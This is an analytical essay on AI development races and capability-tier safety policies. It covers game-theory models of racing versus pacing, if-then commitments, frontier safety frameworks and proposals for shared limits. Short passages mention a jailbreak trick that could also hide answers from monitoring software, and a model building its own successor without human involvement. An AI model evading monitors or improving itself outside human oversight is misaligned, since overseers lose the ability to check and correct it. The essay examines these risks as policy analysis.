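*Racing to Ruin* analyses this case more formally, with two firms that advance until each stops for good. The danger works as though disaster struck at an unknown level of technology. If the firms can see each other stop, neither goes past the point where the hazard, meaning the risk of disaster per further unit of technology, equals the rate at which a firm in a tie can raise its profit by pulling ahead. In one example, that rate is 0.8 per unit, and the hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over about 3.5 units. The chance of disaster by then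 is 78%. A firm whose rival never advanced would stop after 1.9 units, at a 44% chance of disaster, so competition accounts for only part of the danger.

The firms stop because the hazard rises. If it stayed at 0.25 however far they went, they would never stop, and disaster would eventually be certain.

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, is more hopeful about a hidden threshold. He argues that the contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears once players act over time, because they can agree to stay at a level they have survived. Suppose a developer's systems are worth 30 to it, each further unit adds 1, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 50 units. If the developer adds d units, it ends up with 30 + d with probability 1 − d/50, and nothing otherwise. Its best choice is a single jump of 10 units, at a 20% risk. If it survives, its systems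 are worth 40 and 40 units of the range remain. Another unit would add 1 but carry a 1 in 40 chance of losing 40, so the developer stops.

If its systems had been worth 100 at the start, it would not have moved at all. Developers with more to lose are therefore more willing to stay where they are. When there are several players, they will usually jump further than is best for the group, because each ignores the others' losses. In one example in Diekert (2015), an earlier version of the work, caution was still the better choice unless a player thought the others were very likely to be aggressive. All of this assumes that a catastrophe would follow without delay.

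If danger rises smoothly, the game depends on how steeply it rises. At one percentage point per unit, the two developers are in a prisoners' dilemma, and at ten points they are in a coordination game. Since some danger may remain after they stop, they also have to agree on how much to accept.

Nobody has located a sharp threshold in AI risk to within a few units of capability. If one exists, it could lie anywhere in a wide range, and if risk instead rises continuously, developers don't know how steeply. Either way, the shape of the risk alone doesn't give them an obvious place to stop.

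### A safe region without a step

Developers could have such a place even if danger never jumps. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a speed of zero to a maximum of one. A safety level, which might represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. If D is the distance of the leading system above the safety level, the hazard is

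λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a jump at the boundary, which may be zero, and φ(D) starts at zero and can grow with the distance D. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A_i whose rival has capability A_j earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

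The firms can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means advancing along the safety level at speed g. To compare hazards of different shapes, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the boundary worth the same amount. The result depends on two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below it, racing is worth more to them than safety, and no agreement to pace can last. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing. If the hazard is above it, a firm slightly ahead on the boundary gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, because there is no danger until the rival catches up. Racing by both firms is then unstable. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing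 are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table also uses a discount rate of 3 for the firms' future profit and gives values as multiples of a firm's current rate of profit.

| Constant hazard above the safety level | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
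| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

These are rates per unit of time, and the model doesn't fix how long a unit is. If a unit is 20 years, the discount rate is 15% a year, the cutoffs are hazards of 2.5% and 5% a year, and the three hazards in the table are 1.5%, 4.5% and 6% a year.

The two cutoffs correspond to the gains of 0.5 and 3 in the earlier example. Developers who choose only once are in a prisoners' dilemma when the expected loss lies between those gains. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can cooperate in that range because each sees what the other does and can respond.

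Racing and pacing can both be stable even when the hazard rises continuously. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is zero at the boundary of the safe region and rises in a straight line beyond it, steeply enough to give an effective hazard of 0.9. Both outcomes are stable, just as they are with a sudden jump to 0.9. But this requires both firms to know where the safe region ends, and the model assumes they can observe the safety level at all times. Nobody can currently measure the state of alignment research against an AI model's capability in this way. If the boundary could be anywhere, the firms are again searching for a hidden threshold.

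Firms also have to act before their capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Capabilities above the safety level stay dangerous during a pause, and pausing sacrifices growth. With a hazard of 4.5% a year in the 20-year version, two tied firms would wait up to about two and a half years for safety to catch up. If it needed longer, they would rather race. Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs. At g = 0.8 they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so at a hazard of 0.3, firms that could only race before can now either race or pace.

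Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard is only just high enough to justify it. If firms hide new models for some time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the 20-year version, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 12 years at a hazard of 4.5% a year, but only up to about ten months at 2.75%, just above the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, and would find pacing easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

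### Safety by degrees and by numbers

Risk can also vary smoothly with how careful developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. The winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, so when μ is large, capability matters more than taking risks. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

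Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. For two teams, it falls to zero if enmity drops to 0.5. Rivals can therefore reach complete safety even if the risk has no threshold, but they do so gradually, as they become less hostile or fewer in number.

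In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster can become more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows both. The teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can use it to check whether a rival has slowed down and respond if it hasn't. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether developers can react to what they learn.

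The threshold in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) is the share of people in a group who must follow a set of ethical rules for the rules to work. If too few follow them, everyone in the group risks a loss. In the model, people imitate those who do well, and following the rules benefits a person only if their choice is likely enough to decide whether the group succeeds.

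Suppose a person gives up a tenth of what they have by following the rules and loses half of it on average if the group fails, and half the group must cooperate to succeed. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if one person's choice has more than a 20% chance of being decisive. If half the wider population cooperates, that chance is about 38% in a group of four but 18% in a group of twenty, so cooperating is worthwhile only in the smaller group. LaCroix and Mohseni accordingly recommend small groups and modest rules that require little sacrifice.

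Their threshold could exist whether AI risk jumped or rose smoothly, so it is not evidence for either. It also fits harms that can be prevented when most developers cooperate. It is less suited to a catastrophe that any one developer could cause, because preventing that requires every developer to hold back. If five developers are each independently 80% likely to hold back, a developer who does so has only a 41% chance that the other four will too. If any of them doesn't, that developer's restraint achieves nothing.

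### When an agreement between two rivals is stable

Two powers that already have an agreement must decide whether to keep it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on AI chips able to prove what computations they have run. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of either a catastrophe or losing the race at 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

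U × (1 − p) × q < 1,

where U is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U is 1.5 and p is 10%, so the agreement is stable if q is below 74%. Quick detection would keep q nearer 50%, because the other side could respond before the cheater got far ahead. If p is high enough, cheating is worse than keeping the agreement even for a side certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this condition as p above 1/U, which is 67% here, but their inequality gives p above 1 − 1/U, which is 33%.

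They acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q would fall from 74% to 68%.

The calculation uses a single probability of catastrophe, so it works for any shape of risk curve, but the shape affects how safe the agreement can be. Two powers could eliminate the danger by stopping below a known threshold, whereas some danger would remain if risk rose continuously. If the remaining danger were 5%, keeping the agreement would be worth 0.95 instead of 1, and the limit on q in the original example would fall to 70%.

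### When developers disagree about the danger

These models mostly assume that both sides see the same danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the race is a prisoners' dilemma only if each side ranks the outcomes as supporters of racing do, and argues that racing is not in a country's own interest. Two developers could also disagree about the ranking, so that one thinks they are in a prisoners' dilemma and the other a coordination game.

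Disagreement does the most damage when each developer is sure where the step is, because the most optimistic one then effectively sets the limit for everyone. Suppose one developer is certain the step is at 150 and the other is certain it is at 180. The optimistic developer sees no danger in going to 179. The cautious one expects its rival to cross 150 regardless, so it can't prevent a catastrophe by stopping alone.

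Narrow ranges have the same problem if they don't overlap, as when one developer thinks the step lies between 145 and 155 and the other thinks it lies between 175 and 185. But if both came to consider the two ranges equally likely, each unit between 145 and 155 would add five percentage points of risk. In the earlier example, stopping was worthwhile at three points, so they could agree to stop at 145. They need to share a view of the odds, even if neither knows where the step is. A capability tier could give them a common marker, but a developer that saw no danger there would need another reason to respect it.

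If both think the step could be almost anywhere, small differences over its location matter less, because neither has much reason to stop early. Their beliefs about each other matter more. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would stop if its rival did, but fears that the rival might keep going regardless. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if both are willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop or race to disaster. Faster news of a rival's decision can then make matters worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

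If risk rises continuously with capability, developers may disagree about how steeply it rises. Suppose one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's September model believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second firm expects to do better if both race than if both pace, so the threat of a race won't restrain it. The first would pace with a willing rival, but at a hazard of 0.9 its best response to a rival that always races is to race.

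Governments could divide in the same way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each state has its own threshold for how bad a catastrophe must seem before pausing is its best choice. If the perceived danger is below both thresholds, both states race. If it is above both, they can pause together, provided they trust each other. LaCroix and Mohseni also base behaviour on perceived risk, and suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. Between rivals, however, overstating it could backfire, because a government that suspects exaggeration may discount the warning.

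Aarne and Petrie's formula shows how much such a difference can matter. Suppose two governments both value winning the race at 1.5 and think the first to cheat would win 70% of the time. One believes a race would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it values cheating at 0.84 and keeps the agreement. The other puts the chance at 1%, so it values cheating at 1.04 and breaks the agreement.

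## Whether safety policies with capability tiers assume danger comes in levels

AI developers already publish safety policies with capability tiers. Each tier pairs a level of dangerous capability with the safeguards a model must have once it reaches that level. These tiers seem to imply that danger also comes in levels. If danger rises smoothly instead, the tiers might be a mistake, or they might serve a purpose that doesn't depend on a jump in danger.

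### A promise with a trigger

The tiers are a form of if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if they aren't ready. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this advice, and may keep it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make it work.

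People who expect this capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both accept the promise, because the sceptics expect that keeping it will involve little more than running the tests.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for a capability that triggers safeguards, and gives criteria for choosing one. The capability should need safeguards that are hard to prepare. Without them, there should be a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Fraud may not qualify, because early incidents could lead banks to improve their defences before losses grew too large.

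These criteria select dangers that people can't deal with as they arise. A sharp threshold would create such dangers, but so would a smooth rise that outpaces preparations. If securing a model's weights takes two years and the danger climbs from negligible to severe in one, developers have to start before the danger begins to rise.

Most of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires describe a large change in something that can also change by small amounts. One is the ability to make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, measured for instance by votes changed per campaign dollar. No natural point separates a dramatic increase from a modest one, and Karnofsky says the people who draw these lines are making "educated guesses".

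The limits of testing also affect when safeguards apply. The ideal experiment would have amateurs try to build a real weapon with the model's help, which nobody can responsibly do. Karnofsky suggests a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is feasible, such as having the model coach an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Most tests are much easier. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing one reveals little about how close it is. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near.

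### The tiers in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

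Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". A model reached the 2024 level for biology, which Karnofsky quotes, if it was capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, the company mostly used a single level for each danger and associated it with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words. The company described its levels for misaligned AI as exploratory and set no explicit limit on acceptable risk for them.

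Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In the version Karnofsky describes, a model needed the third level of protection, ASL-3, if it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm. The December 2025 assessment found that Anthropic had defined what its safeguards must achieve at ASL-3 but not at ASL-4. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, basing the new version partly on risk reports. Semafor reported that the company had also weakened its pledge to pause, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

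The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on the amount of computation used in training instead of on capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that the Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that its provider then has stricter duties.

### A jump, a convention or an alarm

A capability tier could mark a real jump in danger. It could also be a convention, like the legal alcohol limit for drivers. A driver just above the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, but police and courts need a definite cutoff. Or reaching a tier could trigger a closer examination of a model, without implying that the model is dangerous.

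OpenAI's definition of Critical comes closest to describing a jump, because creating a new pathway to harm sounds different in kind from widening an existing one, though a new pathway can also open gradually. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level in cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One model might do this on three such systems, its successor on ten and the next on thirty, so OpenAI has to decide how many count as "many".

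The Critical level for self-improvement is more clearly a convention. The December 2025 assessment describes it as achieving a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. AI research may have a natural threshold where feedback overcomes diminishing returns, but this definition doesn't identify it, because a company could become five times as fast by buying more chips while the feedback stayed weak.

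The framework's history also suggests that its levels are a convention. The first version had four levels (low, medium, high and critical), and OpenAI later reduced them to two. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, although Karnofsky's list includes it. OpenAI could make these changes by deciding that a simpler scheme would work better, without discovering that danger itself comes in fewer levels.

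The EU's limit is best understood as a signal to examine a model more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls training computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that regulators can measure early. It recommends using computation as a first filter to pick out models for more scrutiny.

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra serve as both an alarm and a safety limit. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI then collected more evidence and, on 1 September, designated Astra its first Critical model. It had already assigned the High level to a model as a precaution in 2025.

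These precautions aren't evidence against a sharp threshold, since a developer who believed in one but didn't know where it was would be careful too. They do show that a tier can take effect when the evidence becomes worrying, before anyone knows whether a model has the capability. The point at which it takes effect then depends partly on how accurate the tests are. Suppose a tier begins at 150 on a capability index. A developer whose tests are accurate to within 2 points can wait to act until a model scores 148, while one whose tests are accurate only to within 10 points has to act at 140.

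Capability tiers can make sense even if danger rises continuously, but they assume that one set of safeguards is good enough for every model within a tier. Suppose the safeguards prevent 99% of catastrophes, and without them the annual risk would rise from 1% at the bottom of a tier to 20% at the top. The remaining risk rises from 0.01% to 0.2%, a twentyfold increase, while the developer's duties stay the same. If society will accept at most 0.1%, the safeguards stop being adequate once the risk without them passes 10%. A jump in danger inside the tier would be worse, because a model could suddenly become far more dangerous without triggering any new duty. To set a tier properly, a developer therefore has to estimate the risk that remains at the top of it with the safeguards in place.

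### Limiting the risk itself

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose starting from that remaining risk. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

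A developer could derive a capability tier from such a limit. Suppose the chance that a model helps someone kill more than 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 1,000 a year, and ten groups a year would use it to try. Each attempt can then have at most about a 0.01% chance of success. If safeguards reliably stop 99 of every 100 attempts from getting any help, an attempt that does get help can have up to a 1% chance of success. The tier begins at the capability where the model's help would give an attempt more than a 0.01% chance of success, and the safeguards are sufficient until that chance exceeds 1%.

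Starting with a limit on risk is more principled than starting with a capability, because the limit defines what the safeguards are meant to achieve. It works for any shape of risk curve, since a jump just means that risk reaches the limit suddenly. It also lets people compare AI with other dangers and spend money on safety where it reduces risk most. Fixing the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company with an impressive new model to decide that the model's risk must be acceptable. The developer can also replace a safeguard with one that works better, instead of having to use the methods it knew about when it wrote the policy.

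The numbers are hard to obtain. Nobody knows how many groups would try, and if a hundred would instead of ten, the permitted chance of success falls tenfold. Aviation engineers have better data because they can test each system separately. If a plane crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a crash in any given hour is one in a billion. AI safeguards may not fail independently, because a trick that gets a model to answer a harmful question might also hide the answer from the monitoring software.

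A limit on estimated risk also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. Someone has to decide how much risk AI's benefits justify, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

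*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found that, as of December 2025, none expressed acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals. None showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its stated limits.

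The assessment's overall scores, with a median of 18%, are less informative. The assessors did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes AI risk management, and three of them had helped write the scheme they based the criteria on. They scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. But it is easy to check whether a policy gives a probability, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether a tier begins in the right place.

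### Problems with lines on a smooth curve

The most obvious objection to capability tiers is that a small gain in capability can bring a large new duty. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power. If a rule required this monitoring above a certain line, two almost identical models could have very different overheads. Regulators could divide the duty among four lines, each with an overhead of 5%, but they would then have four boundaries to argue about. Another solution is to leave a wide band between two limits. In British nuclear rules, the limits are a hundredfold apart, and a plant between them is neither automatically acceptable nor automatically forbidden.

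Developers may also aim to stay just below a threshold. This is harmless, and even desirable, if the threshold includes a safety margin and measures the right thing. It is a problem for the EU's limit on training computation, because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. If software efficiency triples every year, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations can match one that would have needed about three times as many a year earlier, or nine times as many two years earlier. Increasingly capable models can therefore stay below a fixed limit.

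Lines based on capability have a different weakness. Karnofsky points out that a model may reveal an ability only with better prompts, further training or extra tools, so a developer that wants a low result can try less hard to find it. Outside testers can reduce this temptation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's.

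People will dispute whether models close to a line have crossed it, especially where a policy relies on words such as "meaningful". A rule about the burden of proof can settle many of these disputes. If missing a crossing would do twenty times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards, a developer should add them once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its model has crossed. A policy that requires safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" a crossing applies the same kind of rule without a number. It will produce false alarms, and a company that has too many of them may start to demand stronger evidence.

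A company also needs to plan what it will do when a model reaches a tier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months after publishing that version of the framework, OpenAI was rewriting it because Astra had come close to the Critical level. Karnofsky had hoped that tiers would give companies a timetable for preparing safeguards, but they can do so only if a company decides what the safeguards must be well before a model needs them.

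Tiers may also miss harms that accumulate. According to the December 2025 assessment, OpenAI includes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of human influence might eventually qualify as impossible to remedy, but it would be hard to measure in any single model. This limitation comes more from the choice of risks than from the use of tiers. A government could, for example, require backup systems once essential work depends on AI beyond a set level.

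### Whether an agreed line can hold rivals back

People follow some conventions without being policed. Neither side of the road is naturally safer, but once everyone else drives on the left, anyone who drives on the right endangers themselves. An alcohol limit, by contrast, needs police to enforce it, because a driver slightly over the limit adds only a little danger, usually gets away with it and saves the price of a taxi.

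If risk rises gradually with capability, an agreed limit on AI is like the legal alcohol limit for drivers, because a developer that goes slightly past it profits and probably causes no catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate targets, remarking that only a scientific threshold would be credible. Negotiators can choose any number, but choosing it doesn't make exceeding it catastrophic.

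An agreed line can still help by making cheating easier to recognise and letting rivals agree beforehand how to respond. Without one, if risk rises smoothly, they can argue endlessly about whether the latest model went too far. In the earlier example of two developers, each extra unit of capability added a 1% risk. A developer gained 2 by advancing alone but lost 0.5 if its rival advanced too. Suppose the rival responds to cheating by advancing in every later period, and the payoffs stay the same. The cheating developer gains 2 once and then loses 0.5 each period, so after more than four periods of retaliation it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. If the rival takes two periods to notice, the cheating developer gains 4, and retaliation must last more than eight periods to outweigh that. The threat of retaliation makes the line credible, so the line doesn't have to coincide with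 a natural threshold, but developers must detect cheating quickly and give enough weight to later losses.

Some developers' policies included a response to rivals, though it wasn't designed to protect an agreement. The December 2025 assessment reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic could consider competitors' safeguards when judging their own. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had a dangerous model without equivalent protection. A rival that fears this might hold back. But if it doesn't, both companies end up with weaker protection, which increases the danger that the punishment is meant to prevent.

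Outside penalties avoid that problem. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. The fines give some legal force to a threshold set by convention, but a company could easily earn more than $1 million from a new model. They also give companies a reason to promise less, since each company writes the rules it can be fined for breaking.

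In November 2026, the heads of leading developers proposed common limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested comparing models by how well they predict text. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, and the logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers already track during training. In *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Kanchwala reports that companies would agree not to cross certain limits until their ability to monitor models reached a stated milestone. This would tie the agreement to the state of safety research, much as Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace themselves by a safety level.

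Perplexity has the advantage of falling smoothly, but Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, while skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. Microsoft's head of AI objects that companies' scores aren't directly comparable. If two companies' figures differed by 0.02 just because they tested on different text, the error would equal about a tenth of the fall since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

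*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes perplexity as one measure among several but notes that it covers only pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Later training and better tools can make a model much more dangerous without changing its score. A perplexity limit could therefore show whether a company had kept its word, but it would reveal little about how dangerous the company's models were. It might be enough for an alarm but would be a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs.

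OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared capability thresholds. Developers would demonstrate the necessary safeguards before reaching each one. OpenAI wants the thresholds shared so that cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage. Shared rules address the weakness in Anthropic's old pledge, under which one company would stop while its competitors continued.

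Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. His plan also includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent a model from immediately building its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a trial version, waiting 14 days after training a new model before using it for research into the next model's capabilities.

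A waiting period limits how fast capability rises, so rivals could agree on one without first agreeing where danger begins. Whether risk rises smoothly or has a hidden step, the wait gives people time to test each model, although a model that has already crossed the step may do damage during the wait. The rule would also need a cutoff set by convention, because regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough to make the waiting period unnecessary.
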